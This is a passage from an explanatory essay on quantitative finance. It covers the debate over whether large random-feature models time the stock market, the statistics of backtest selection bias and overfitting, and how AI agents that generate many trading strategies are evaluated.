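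In a second experiment, he kept the returns and changed the predictors. He rebuilt each predictor's history after randomly flipping the signs of its monthly shocks. The new predictors were as persistent as the originals and had shocks of the same size in the same months, but the direction of their movements carried no information. The table shows information ratios relative to the market.

| Strategy | Actual data | Returns that reverse | Predictors with random signs |
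|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features, ridgeless | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| Similarity formula | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.28 |
| Volatility-timed momentum | 0.39 | −0.43 | 0.39 |

When returns tended to reverse, the large model still gave positive weights to recent returns and lost money. According to Yang's summary, Kelly and Malamud reply that a model naturally fails to find patterns between predictors and returns if someone changes only the returns. Nagel answers that last month's return is among the 15 inputs, so the model had the information it needed to detect reversals.

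Both are partly right. The artificial reversals give the combined series autocorrelations of only about −0.1 and −0.15 at one and two months, and an autocorrelation estimated from 12 observations has a standard error of about 0.3. No method could have learned the reversals reliably from a window that short. But a model that had found nothing should have broken even on average, and this one lost money. The t-statistic of its negative alpha is only −1.8, so the algebra, which implies the loss, is better evidence.

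The experiment with random signs left about nine tenths of the information ratio intact. Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test with fake predictors that were as persistent as the real ones and had the same correlations with one another, but in their test the performance disappeared. Nagel points out that the fake predictors, unlike the real ones, had constant volatility. The two results are consistent if the strategy's profits depend on when the predictors are volatile and hardly at all on which way they move.

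### Why the Sharpe ratio can look good when R² is zero

A forecast that never changes has no timing ability, and its R² against a benchmark equal to that constant is zero. An investor who sizes positions by such a forecast holds the same amount of stock every month and earns the market's Sharpe ratio, which was 0.51 in Guo and colleagues' 1931–2020 data. A strategy can collect part of that reward just by holding stocks most of the time. Slides from the Jacobs Levy Center (2022) describe the 12,000-feature strategy as "long-only at heart".

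If returns are independent from month to month, the average of the last 12 returns is a poor forecast, with a squared error about 8% larger than that of the true long-run mean. Yet with a market Sharpe ratio of 0.51, positions proportional to this average would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.23 even if returns were unpredictable, because the average position is positive. Guo and colleagues found that the actual strategy had a ratio of 0.43, so something besides a positive average position also contributed.

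Alpha excludes the return from a strategy's average market exposure, but it can still be positive when nobody can forecast returns. Suppose half of all months are calm, with a standard deviation of 4%, and half are turbulent, with 8%. The expected excess return is 0.6% a month in both. An investor who can tell them apart holds a full position in calm months and a quarter position in turbulent ones. This raises the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.33 to 0.41 and produces an alpha of 0.135% a month. If we treat the positions as return forecasts and scale them to the correct average, their R² is about −0.3%.

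Thus a good Sharpe ratio or alpha can come from holding stocks, from adjusting to risk, or from forecasting returns. Kelly and colleagues never claimed a high R², and they are right that an investor can profit from holding stocks and adjusting to risk. Showing that a model forecasts returns requires comparisons that remove the effects of both.

### What the intercept changes

The original regression has no intercept, and much of the argument depends on this choice. The economist Jonathan Berk criticised it in 2023, and Daniel Buncic (2025), in *Simplified*, reported that the advantage of larger models disappears when he includes an intercept and combines the random draws differently.

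Kelly and Malamud give two reasons for leaving out the intercept. They consider the average monthly return, about 0.7%, close to zero. They also argue that an intercept leads the model towards ordinary momentum, and they wanted to see what the model could find without one. Guo and colleagues reject the first reason because the regression uses returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

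With an intercept, adding one percentage point to all 12 returns in the window raises the forecast by exactly one point, so the weights must sum to 1. The sum can no longer fall when predictors become volatile, as it fell from 0.62 to 0.35 in the three-month example. An intercept therefore removes the volatility timing that comes from the size of the sum and leaves a forecast much closer to a plain 12-month average.

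In a third version, the weights sum to 0. The researcher subtracts each feature's average within the window and still leaves out the intercept. The forecast then ignores the average return and uses only differences between the months in the window. Guo and colleagues ran all three versions for 1931–2020, and the table shows the ridgeless results. The "Correlation" column shows the correlation with the returns of a strategy based on the 12-month average, and the last column controls for that strategy as well as the market.

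| Version | Sum of weights | Sharpe ratio | Correlation | t-statistic of alpha | t-statistic with both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no intercept | Varies | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| With intercept | 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| Centred features, no intercept | 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 12-month average | 1 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 2.70 | |

With an intercept, the model's R² is −1% against the 12-month average, so its forecasts are slightly worse than the average. The model's Sharpe ratio of 0.45 is barely above the simple strategy's 0.43 and below the market's 0.51. The t-statistic of its alpha falls from 3.18 to 1.46 with the extra control. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model has no timing ability beyond the historical average. Their "historical average" covers only 12 months, so the strategy they compare the model with is itself a form of momentum. That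 strategy's alpha is significant over the full period.

A heavier penalty makes the model's forecasts track the 12-month average return even more closely. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, found a correlation of 97.5% between the two for a heavily penalised model.

The evidence against the original version is weaker. Its t-statistic with both controls is 1.88, or 1.81 with the penalty of 1,000 that gave Kelly and colleagues their best Sharpe ratio. Both are a little below the usual threshold of 1.96. Its returns have a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the 12-month average strategy. Some alpha remains after controlling for the 12-month average, but Nagel's benchmark, which also varies its positions with predictor volatility, accounts for most of the alpha.

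The centred version comes closest to testing whether the model learned from its predictors, because it can profit only from differences between months. Its Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and t-statistic of 1.67 are positive but weak.

### The years after 1975

From 1975 to 2020, the Sharpe ratio was 0.56 for the market, 0.35 for the 12-month average strategy and 0.34 for the ridgeless model with an intercept. The model's alpha had a t-statistic of 0.97, or 0.24 after Guo and colleagues controlled for the 12-month average strategy, and its R² was again −1%. The original version without an intercept performed similarly, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 and a t-statistic of 1.25. Nagel likewise found that almost all the abnormal gains of the large model and his simple rule came before the 1970s.

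An insignificant alpha over 46 years is limited evidence by itself. A strategy whose true information ratio stayed at its full-sample value of 0.31 would have an expected t-statistic of about 2.1 over that period and would miss the 5% threshold almost half the time. If the ratio had halved, as Kelly and colleagues' figures suggest, the expected t-statistic would be about 1. The later data are therefore not enough to distinguish a weaker effect from none. But the large model and momentum did fade together, which fits the view that the model is a version of momentum.

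Guo and colleagues also tested whether the predictors improved the forecasts. For each forecast, they replaced the 12-month block of features with a block from a randomly chosen part of the history, kept the actual returns, and refitted the model. They repeated this 100 times, using the version with an intercept and a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The real predictors gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, at the 33rd percentile of the scrambled runs, and a lower R² than any of those runs.

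The Sharpe ratio part of this test is not very sensitive. In 48% of months, cross-validation chose the largest penalty available, which leaves the predictors almost no influence. As a result, the middle 90% of the scrambled Sharpe ratios lay between 0.42 and 0.44. The test shows that the predictors added nothing to a model in which they had little influence, but it doesn't show what they contributed to the ridgeless version.

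In one case, though, with a 120-month window and a light penalty, the model's alpha over the full period was still significant at the 5% level after Guo and colleagues controlled for the historical average. It was not significant in either half of the sample, or when they chose the penalty by cross-validation. They had tried three windows and many penalties, and they think the result probably came from that search.

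### Averaging over random draws

Kelly and colleagues reported a Sharpe ratio averaged over 1,000 sets of random features, and Berk objected that no investor could earn it. An investor has to trade on a single set of features or combine the forecasts into one position, and the Sharpe ratio of a combined position generally differs from the average of the separate ratios.

For the largest models, the difference is negligible. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) shows that the variation between draws vanishes as the number of features grows. Nagel likewise found that the return weights hardly differed from one draw to the next.

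The difference matters for small models, and Buncic's result depends on it. Suppose half the variance of a small model's strategy return is specific to its random draw. Averaging the forecasts of 1,000 such models removes almost all of that half, which raises the Sharpe ratio by about 41%. When Buncic averaged the forecasts before measuring performance, performance no longer rose with the number of features. The rising curve in the original paper therefore partly reflects random noise in small sets of features.

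Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of 1,000 small models amounts to a large model. A theoretical result in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) partly supports them. When each model has more features than observations, the error of the combined forecast depends mainly on the total number of features across all the models, so a thousand models with 100 features each would perform much like one model with 100,000. The result does not cover models with fewer features than observations, which here means fewer than 12 features.

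Kelly and Malamud add that the simple models have much lower information ratios, even where their Sharpe ratios are higher. Investors who can already hold the market should care more about the information ratio, because it measures what the strategy adds to their holdings. Whether Buncic's simple models perform better therefore depends on the performance measure and on whether an ensemble of simple models counts as simple.

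### How much twelve months can teach

Nagel calculated how well a ridgeless regression could perform if returns really depended on many predictors. He assumed 1,000 unrelated predictors, a training window of 50 months, and signals strong enough to give a perfectly informed investor an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.67. A strategy based on the regression had a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.03.

This is because a regression with T observations and P predictors can learn about only T directions in a P-dimensional space, even without noise. In this setting, the squared Sharpe ratio is less than T/P times its maximum. With 12 months of data and 12,000 unrelated features, the strategy could reach at most about 3% of the maximum Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe ratio of 0.31 from learned relationships alone would require a market in which perfect knowledge gave a ratio of nearly 10.

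Hasan Fallahgoul reached a similar conclusion in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (2025). He used information theory to derive bounds that rule out learning complex relationships from samples as small as those in the original study.

Kelly and Malamud respond that the model's effective complexity is lower than its nominal complexity, because the features all come from the same 15 inputs and the model does not have to learn 12,000 separate relationships. They also point to implicit regularisation, the shrinkage that comes from choosing the smallest coefficients that fit the data perfectly. According to Kelly's slides, this shrinkage makes the strategy's variance fall as the model grows, even without a penalty, while its expected return rises because a larger model can approximate the true relationship more closely.

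The reply is correct that the bounds do not rule out learning a few simple patterns that many features share. But neither distinction shows that the model found such patterns in 12 months of returns. Nagel notes that the predictors' persistence makes such patterns harder to find, because a regression can learn little from predictors that barely change within the window.

Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025), in *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World*, show that the theoretical Sharpe ratio can fall as the model gets larger if the predictors contain measurement error. The same happened when they added enough noise to the real predictors. Kelly and Malamud call this a special case of their theory and point out that enough added noise will ruin any model. Without added noise, performance rises with size. The disagreement is therefore about how noisy the real predictors are, which an experiment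 with artificial noise cannot establish.

Kelly and colleagues also found that the Sharpe ratio rises with model size in international shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. The rising curve is therefore less likely to be a fluke in US data. But Nagel's similarity argument applies to any market with persistent predictors and a short training window, so the curve alone does not show whether the gains come from learning or built-in momentum.

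The length of the training window is a better clue. A model that learns from data should improve when it has more. Models that use thousands of features to choose among individual stocks do have higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of data than with 12, and Nagel accepts that they probably find real patterns. But the market-timing strategy performs best with 12 months. A changing market could also favour a short window, but built-in momentum explains the result even if the model learns nothing from 12 months of data.

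### Predictor volatility as an economic signal

The experiments on both sides suggest that the timing of predictor volatility was essential to the strategy's profits. Kelly and Malamud consider this economically meaningful and think rules based on predictor volatility describe what the model found more accurately than momentum does. Volatile interest rates, credit spreads and valuations are plausible signs of trouble, and a model that reduces its position when they appear is using information from its predictors.

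Guo and colleagues tested a strategy that ignores past returns and holds more stocks when the predictors are less volatile. For 1931–2020 its Sharpe ratio was 0.50 and its alpha had a t-statistic of 2.1, which fell to 0.96 after they controlled for the 12-month average strategy. In 1975–2020 the Sharpe ratio was again 0.50, but the market's was 0.56 and the alpha's t-statistic was only 0.2. Predictor volatility may have been a useful signal in the earlier decades, but the evidence that it added anything later is very weak.

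Even if the signal is real, the model did not learn from returns that it should take smaller positions when predictors are volatile. The similarity formula shrinks positions automatically, and would do so even in a market where volatile predictors came before high returns. Nagel shows this algebraically for the ridgeless model with a short window. An assumption built into a model can still improve its forecasts, so Kelly and Malamud can argue that the formula is a sensible starting point for financial data, much as ridge regression starts by assuming that coefficients are small.

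Finding out whether this strategy will keep working requires new data and will take a long time. If its information ratio is still 0.31, its alpha would need about 40 years of new returns to reach an expected t-statistic of 1.96. If the ratio has halved, it would need about 160 years.

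## Choosing the best of many backtests

When Guo and colleagues found one version of the 12,000-feature model whose alpha stayed significant, they suspected that their own search over windows and penalties had produced the result. Most researchers try different predictors, training windows and trading thresholds on the same history, and they usually report the version that did best. That version's record then overstates what it will earn, because it probably did best partly by luck. This overstatement, called selection bias, arises even if every backtest is free of errors and uses only information available at the time.

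### How good the best of many useless rules looks

If a trading rule has no skill, its true Sharpe ratio is zero, but its measured annual Sharpe ratio over y years varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√y. That is 0.45 for five years and 0.22 for twenty. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, point out that a longer history reduces this error but more frequent observations do not.

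Now suppose a researcher tests N such rules, all independent of one another, and keeps the best. Measured in standard errors, the winner's Sharpe ratio averages about

(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, e ≈ 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 100 the formula gives 2.53, close to the exact answer of 2.51. With five years of data, the best of 100 useless rules therefore has an average Sharpe ratio of 2.51 × 0.447, or about 1.12. That is more than twice what the US market earned from 1931 to 2020.

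| Independent rules tried | Average best Sharpe ratio, 5 years | Average best Sharpe ratio, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

The bias grows slowly after the first few trials. Testing a million rules would raise the five-year figure only to about 2.2, but testing ten is enough to produce a respectable Sharpe ratio even when none of them has any predictive power.

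Bailey and colleagues also calculate that keeping the best Sharpe ratio among useless rules to an average of 1 takes five years of data for 45 rules, 6.4 years for 100 and 10.6 years for 1,000. They write that a researcher who tries more than 45 rules on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a useless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. This is an exaggeration, since the chance that at least one useless rule exceeds 1 is about 44% with 45 rules and 72% with 100.

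A researcher can also profit from a losing rule by doing the opposite, so many researchers look for the largest t-statistic in absolute value. Among K independent useless rules, this maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln 2K). At K = 100 the formula gives 3.26, nearly a fifth above the true average of about 2.75. Nikolopoulos simulated the search on 1,000 artificial histories of 2,520 trading days and found an average of 2.79. At the usual threshold of 1.96, which corresponds to the 5% level, ten independent tests of useless rules have a 40% chance of producing at least one false discovery, and 100 tests have a 99.4% chance.

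The selected rule's performance on later data does not have this bias. In the same simulations, its average absolute t-statistic on data the search had not used stayed near 0.8, the value expected from pure noise, whether the search covered one rule or 1,000.

Even so, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, advise against relying on held-out data. Market history is public, so a researcher has probably already used the held-out years, or at least knows what happened in them. A short series also leaves little to hold out. If a forecaster holds out five years of a ten-year series, the Sharpe ratio in those five years has a standard error of 0.45, which is too large to distinguish a good rule from a useless one. Bailey and colleagues add that holding out data does not account for how many rules the researcher tried. That matters if the researcher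 used the held-out data in the search, but otherwise the number of trials does not bias the result.

If the rules differ in skill, the one with the best backtest can still be the best choice available. Suppose their true Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over five years, the variance of the measured ratios is 0.09 from skill plus 0.20 from luck. The best of 100 rules will have a measured ratio of about 1.35 on average. Its true ratio will average 0.09/0.29, or 0.31, times that, which is 0.42. The researcher should therefore expect less than a third of the winner's measured performance to continue. The factor of 0.31 is the same kind of calibration slope as in the regression on one real predictor.

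### Rules that resemble one another

Real searches often consist of small variations on one idea, such as a moving average over 200 days instead of 190. A hundred near-copies offer fewer chances for a lucky result than a hundred unrelated rules do. Nikolopoulos measures this with an effective number of trials:

K_eff = K² / (sum of squared correlations)

The sum covers every ordered pair of rules, including each rule paired with itself. If the rules are independent, only the K self-pairs count, and K_eff equals K. If all the rules are identical, K_eff is 1. For 100 rules with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the sum is 100 + 9,900 × 0.81 = 8,119, so

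K_eff = 10,000 / 8,119 ≈ 1.2

This figure understates the risk of the search. With correlations of 0.9, the rules share nine tenths of the variance in their results, and the other tenth is specific to each rule. The shared part averages zero and does not affect which rule the researcher picks. But picking the largest of the 100 individual parts still adds √0.1 × 2.51 = 0.79 standard errors on average, which is a Sharpe ratio of 0.35 over five years. The best of three independent useless rules would have an average Sharpe ratio only slightly higher than this.

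Nikolopoulos found the same problem in simulations. When 500 rules formed a single family with correlations of 0.6, K_eff was 2.8, which implied an average largest t-statistic of 1.34, but the actual average was 2.56. K_eff worked well when the rules fell into many families of near-identical copies.

Turning forecasts into trades can also make similar models less alike. Nikolopoulos took 1,000 sets of forecasts with pairwise correlations of 0.9. When he traded in proportion to the forecasts, K_eff was 1.24 and the average largest t-statistic was 1.82. When he traded only on forecasts more than two standard deviations from zero, K_eff rose to 3.34 and the average largest t-statistic to 2.63. Each model then traded only on the few days when its forecast was extreme, and those days often differed between models. A researcher who measures the correlation between the forecasts instead of the resulting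 returns will therefore underestimate the extent of the search.

### White's Reality Check and Hansen's refinement

The econometrician Halbert White proposed a test in 2000 that avoids counting effective trials. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, set out the steps of this "Reality Check":

1. Calculate how much each rule beat the benchmark on average, and record the largest gain.
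2. Draw a new sample of dates from the history, with replacement, and use the same dates for every rule.
3. For each rule, subtract its actual average gain from its average gain in the new sample. This removes any real advantage and leaves only luck.
4. Record the largest of these differences, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The p-value is the share of repetitions in which luck alone produced a larger figure than the actual winner's. Each repetition uses the same redrawn dates for every rule, which preserves the correlations between rules, so near-copies of a rule raise the threshold very little. Researchers usually draw blocks of neighbouring dates to preserve short-run dependence too.

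The Reality Check needs the full return history of every rule tried, including those the researcher abandoned. It also assumes that every rule is exactly as good as the benchmark, which makes the test too conservative when the search includes very poor rules. An erratic rule that has lost heavily has no real chance of being the best, but its large fluctuations still raise the threshold after step 3. A researcher could therefore cause the test to miss a good rule by adding many bad ones.

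Peter Hansen corrected this in 2005 with two changes. He divides each rule's gain by its standard error, so that erratic rules do not dominate the maximum. He also keeps the poor average of clearly inferior rules instead of resetting it to zero. A rule counts as clearly inferior if its t-statistic is below −√(2 ln ln T), where T is the number of observations. With 60 monthly observations, the cut-off is about −1.7. Like White's test, Hansen's needs a complete record of trials.

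### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A simpler correction needs the winner's returns and only a summary of the other trials. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the winner with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N useless rules would show. The threshold is

SR₀ = √V × (expected maximum for N trials)

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials and the expected maximum comes from the formula above. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

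Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼(kurtosis − 1) × SR²) ]

Here SR and SR₀ are per period, not annual, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator allows for returns that are lopsided or have frequent extremes.

Suppose the best of 100 independent trials has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.3 over 60 months, and the trials' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45. The annual threshold is then 1.13. If returns are normally distributed, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.64. The same calculation with a threshold of zero, which ignores the search, gives 0.997.

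Users commonly require a value of 0.95, which in this example takes an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. This is stricter than an ordinary 5% test. If all 100 rules were useless, the best would exceed roughly 1.5 in only 5% of searches, and 1.9 in well under 1%. The threshold is higher because the formula adds the full sampling error of a single rule to the expected maximum, although the best of 100 varies less than half as much from one search to the next. Some users also misread the result as the probability that the rule has skill, which the formula can't give because it doesn't account for how common skill is.

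N and V are the inputs that matter most, but published backtests rarely report either. In *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading*, Da Costa and Gebbie (2020) estimated both with an algorithm that groups similar strategies into clusters. These estimates depend on where the algorithm draws the boundaries between clusters.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The other paper by Bailey and colleagues asks whether choosing the past winner is any better than choosing at random. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the rule with the best record in one sample ranks below the median in another. To estimate it, a researcher

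1. divides the history into an even number of blocks, such as 16;
2. selects half the blocks and finds the rule that performed best in them;
3. ranks that rule against the others in the remaining blocks;
4. repeats this for every way of choosing the blocks, and counts how often the winner ranks below the median.

With 16 blocks there are 12,870 splits. If no rule has any skill, the best rule in one half is equally likely to finish above or below the median in the other, so the estimate averages 50%. A value near zero means the ranking persists. *Backtesting and Validation*, a set of course notes, gives 5% as the limit that Bailey and colleagues proposed.

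The method needs every rule's returns on the same dates, but it doesn't need a forecasting equation or a separate test period. Koshiyama and Firoozye object that the splits overlap heavily. Each block is used for selection in exactly half the splits, so all 12,870 comparisons reuse the same 16 blocks of data. Treating the comparisons as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate. Koshiyama and Firoozye also note that many splits break chronological order, which can matter when returns are dependent.

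A short history makes the overlap worse. Dividing 60 months into ten blocks gives 252 splits, but each half contains only 30 months. A Sharpe ratio measured over 30 months has a standard error of about 0.63. Even if every rule is useless, the probability estimated from a single history could easily be far from 50%.

### What happened to 888 trading algorithms

Quantopian was an online platform where members wrote and tested trading algorithms. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their performance on at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more often a member had backtested an algorithm, the larger the gap between its backtested and later performance, as selection bias would predict.

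The figure is also low because of luck, which alone gives an annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months a standard error of 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, and members had tested each algorithm only once, on five years of data, the backtest would still explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results. The link with repeated testing is therefore more specific evidence of overfitting than the low figure is, although members who tested more may also have written more complicated algorithms.

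Other features of the backtests, such as volatility and the largest loss from a peak, were more useful for predicting later results. A machine learning model that combined many features explained 17% of the variation in those results among algorithms left out of its training. But these algorithms traded in much the same markets as the ones used for training, so the model may partly have learned which trading styles suited that period.

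### Selection inherited from earlier research

A researcher can run one carefully designed backtest and still benefit from other people's searches. Suppose a model uses data up to 1986 to predict stock returns in 1987, and one of its inputs is a ratio that became famous in 2005 because it had worked in the preceding decades. The model's data end in 1986, but the ratio was chosen for its record over a period that includes 1987 and later years.

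Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, tried to remove this advantage. They created 18,113 signals by transforming each of 240 accounting variables in up to 76 ways, such as taking changes and ratios. They then trained boosted trees on these signals to predict which stocks would do well. Each year from 1987 to 2019, the strategy bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. The table compares the strategy's annual Sharpe ratios with those from an earlier study by Shihao Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who used published signals.

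| Inputs and method | Equal weight on each stock | Weight by company size |
|---|---|---|
| Published signals, boosted trees (Gu, Kelly and Xiu) | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| 18,113 signals, boosted trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| 18,113 signals, simple ranking | 1.60 | 1.17 |

The strategy built on the broad universe still earned 0.95% a month with equal weights (t-statistic 6.6) and 0.40% when weighted by company size (t-statistic 2.3). Its returns stayed positive after estimated trading costs and were stronger among small companies. A similar strategy based only on past returns lost money after costs.

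When Li and colleagues gave their own boosted trees a collection of published signals, the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio was 3.64. The weaker result therefore came from the inputs rather than their code, and hidden selection is one obvious explanation for the difference.

The simple ranking in the last row of the table suggests another explanation. Li and colleagues sorted the 18,113 signals each year by past performance, then bet on the top tenth and against the bottom tenth. This used no hindsight about which signals would become famous, yet it did much better than the boosted trees. Part of the trees' shortfall therefore came from giving a flexible algorithm thousands of mostly useless inputs. Li and colleagues stress this explanation and cite an estimate that publication bias inflates the returns of published signals by only about 12%. Published collections also include signals based on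 recent prices, which the accounting universe lacks, so the gap between the Sharpe ratios does not measure the effect of hindsight alone.

### How many published predictors are false?

Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued in 2016 that most claimed findings about what predicts stock returns are probably false. They counted more than 300 published factors, which are characteristics or risks that supposedly explain why some stocks earn more than others. Researchers must have tried many more, so Harvey and his co-authors proposed that a new factor should have a t-statistic above about 3 instead of 2.

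Theis Jensen, Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. They rebuilt 153 factors with data from 93 countries and judged that more than four fifths replicated. Their statistical model estimates all the factors together and shrinks each one's alpha towards zero and towards the alphas of similar factors. A conventional correction only raises the threshold with each additional test, but in this model additional factors can strengthen the evidence. If many related factors earn positive returns, any one of them is less likely to be a fluke.

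The two conclusions depend on how many of the ideas researchers test are real. Suppose they test 1,000 ideas, and each real effect has an expected t-statistic of 2.

| Share of ideas that are real | Share of discoveries that are false, threshold 1.96 | Share of discoveries that are false, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 24% |
| 50% | 9% | 2% |

If only one idea in twenty is real, Harvey and his co-authors are right that most discoveries at the usual threshold are false. If half are real, most discoveries are true, and the stricter threshold discards 84% of the real effects to remove a few false ones.

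Jensen and his co-authors use published factors to estimate how common and how large real effects are. If thousands of failed factors went unpublished, their estimate is too optimistic. Their best response is that the factors also earned returns in other countries and in years that the original researchers had not studied, and the original search could not have inflated those returns.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as false. Jensen and his co-authors count a factor as replicated if its return is positive, even when it is much smaller than the published one or too small to cover trading costs, which would disappoint an investor who believed the original paper. Their optimism does not carry over easily to forecasts of the whole US market. They could pool 153 factors across many countries, but a market forecaster has only the history of one market, and most of the usual predictors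 failed there after 1975.

### Testing the whole procedure on data with no predictability

All these corrections start from a list of trials, which may not exist when an algorithm tunes itself or a researcher makes many small decisions along the way. The synthetic-data audit that Nikolopoulos proposed in April 2026 needs no such list, because it tests the complete procedure. It uses five kinds of artificial market:

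- pure random noise
- calm and turbulent periods that alternate at random
- prices that bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes
- returns driven by a common factor with an average of zero
- volatility that rises and falls gradually

The audit first runs a procedure in walk-forward tests on artificial datasets that contain no profit an investor could really earn. If the procedure makes no significant profits there, the audit applies it to real data and compares the winning strategy's t-statistic during the search with its t-statistic afterwards.

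The rule for failing, as Nikolopoulos states it, could miss a leak. He takes the cut-off from repeated runs of the same procedure on synthetic data, so a leak would raise both the cut-off and the result. Using the ordinary threshold of 1.96, as he does in many of his simulations, avoids this problem.

In those simulations, Nikolopoulos tuned boosted trees over 400 settings on random returns, so any pattern they found was spurious. The best version was still significant during the search in 88% of runs, although the effective number of trials was only 2.9. The best version of a penalised linear regression with 400 settings was significant in 36% of runs, and the best of 400 independent rules in 100%. On later data, the winners of all three searches were significant in only 5% to 7% of runs.

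He also checked whether a walk-forward test would detect real predictability, using simulated returns in which a large move on one day partly continued on the next. The procedure chose its trading threshold on the first six years of each ten-year history, and he tested it on the last four. A pattern that explained about 0.8% of the variance of daily returns passed in 64% of histories, and one that explained 0.2% passed in 16%. An investor who knew these patterns could have achieved annual Sharpe ratios of about 1.4 and 0.7. When a weak pattern appeared only after very rare moves, the pass rate fell to the false-alarm rate. Passing is therefore informative, but many real signals would fail on a record of this length.

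One of the case studies applies deep learning to an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. On data after 2015, the model's alpha relative to holding the fund was 0.39% a year, with a p-value of 0.93. The model traded on 69% of days in calm markets and 89% in volatile ones. Volatile inputs push its scores past its fixed trading thresholds more often whether or not it can forecast anything, so the higher rate doesn't show that it was responding to information. On synthetic returns with no predictability, the same procedure also traded more in volatile periods, at a rate of 79% compared with 69% in calm ones.

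In the second returns case, a ridge regression chose among 25 portfolios of US stocks grouped by size and valuation. Its strategy had a t-statistic of 3.2 over 419 months. After adjustment for exposure to the market, company size and valuation, its alpha still had a t-statistic of 2.7. The adjustment did not include momentum, so it does not rule out momentum as a source of the profit. Nikolopoulos's abstract describes many apparent findings as artefacts, but neither returns case shows a finding to be an artefact, because the first found no profit and the alpha in the second remained after adjustment. His third case, on volatility, concerns cross-validation.

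### Strategies that AI generates in bulk

An AI agent can test more ideas in an afternoon than a human researcher could in a year. In Liu's experiment, four agents often mistook the results of such a search for real predictability. Gencay built a system that records every strategy an agent tests, which provides the trial count needed for the corrections (*What survives honest evaluation?*, 2026). In this system, the agent can combine only approved inputs, none of which contains future information.

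GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, two language models weaker than the best now available, each proposed 100 strategies for trading shares in 453 large US companies. The models had access to results only for 2017–2021, and Gencay tested the winning strategies on data from 2022–2025.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | 1.69 | 0.44 |
| Same strategy, 2022–2025 | 0.18 | −0.33 |
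| Deflated Sharpe ratio | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | 1% | 51% |

GPT-4.1's winning strategy had beaten an equal-weighted portfolio of the stocks, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15 in the first period. After 102 recorded trials, the Sharpe ratio threshold that accounts for luck was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was below 0.95. The probability of backtest overfitting did not reveal this weakness because it measures rank, and the strategy kept its rank among candidates that mostly lost money.

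The strategy rightly failed the deflated Sharpe ratio test, since it collapsed shortly afterward, but it failed only because Gencay counted all 102 trials. GPT-4.1's valid proposals used just 22 different combinations of inputs. If we count 22 trials and keep the variance the same, the threshold falls to about 0.93 and the deflated Sharpe ratio rises to about 0.96, so the strategy would have passed.

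The four-year test period is also too short to show that a strategy lacks skill. The 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio of GPT-4.1's winning strategy ran from −0.80 to 1.14, so the true ratio could have been zero or excellent. In five smaller runs of 18 trials each, GPT-4.1 produced the same family of strategies each time. All five winners made money in 2022–2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but failed the deflated test. Because the strategies were so similar and traded in the same years, the five results provide little more evidence than one. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to reach a t-statistic of 2.

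A larger search would not get around this, because it raises the threshold. With the same variance across trials, the threshold for 10,000 candidates is about one and a half times as high as for 100. An idea that someone specifies in advance and tests once faces almost no deflation, but it can still fail. Gencay ran the same tests on a gold fund with the rules he used for trading. They earned 34% in 2007–2016 but lost 13% in 2017–2025, when gold gained 257%.

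Corrections for search also assume that each backtest is sound. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that one strategy can produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting software, even if it passes every test for overfitting. Leakage is even harder to catch with such tests. Gencay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 35 in the first period, 52 in the second, and a perfect deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

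## How cross-validation fails on short and dependent series

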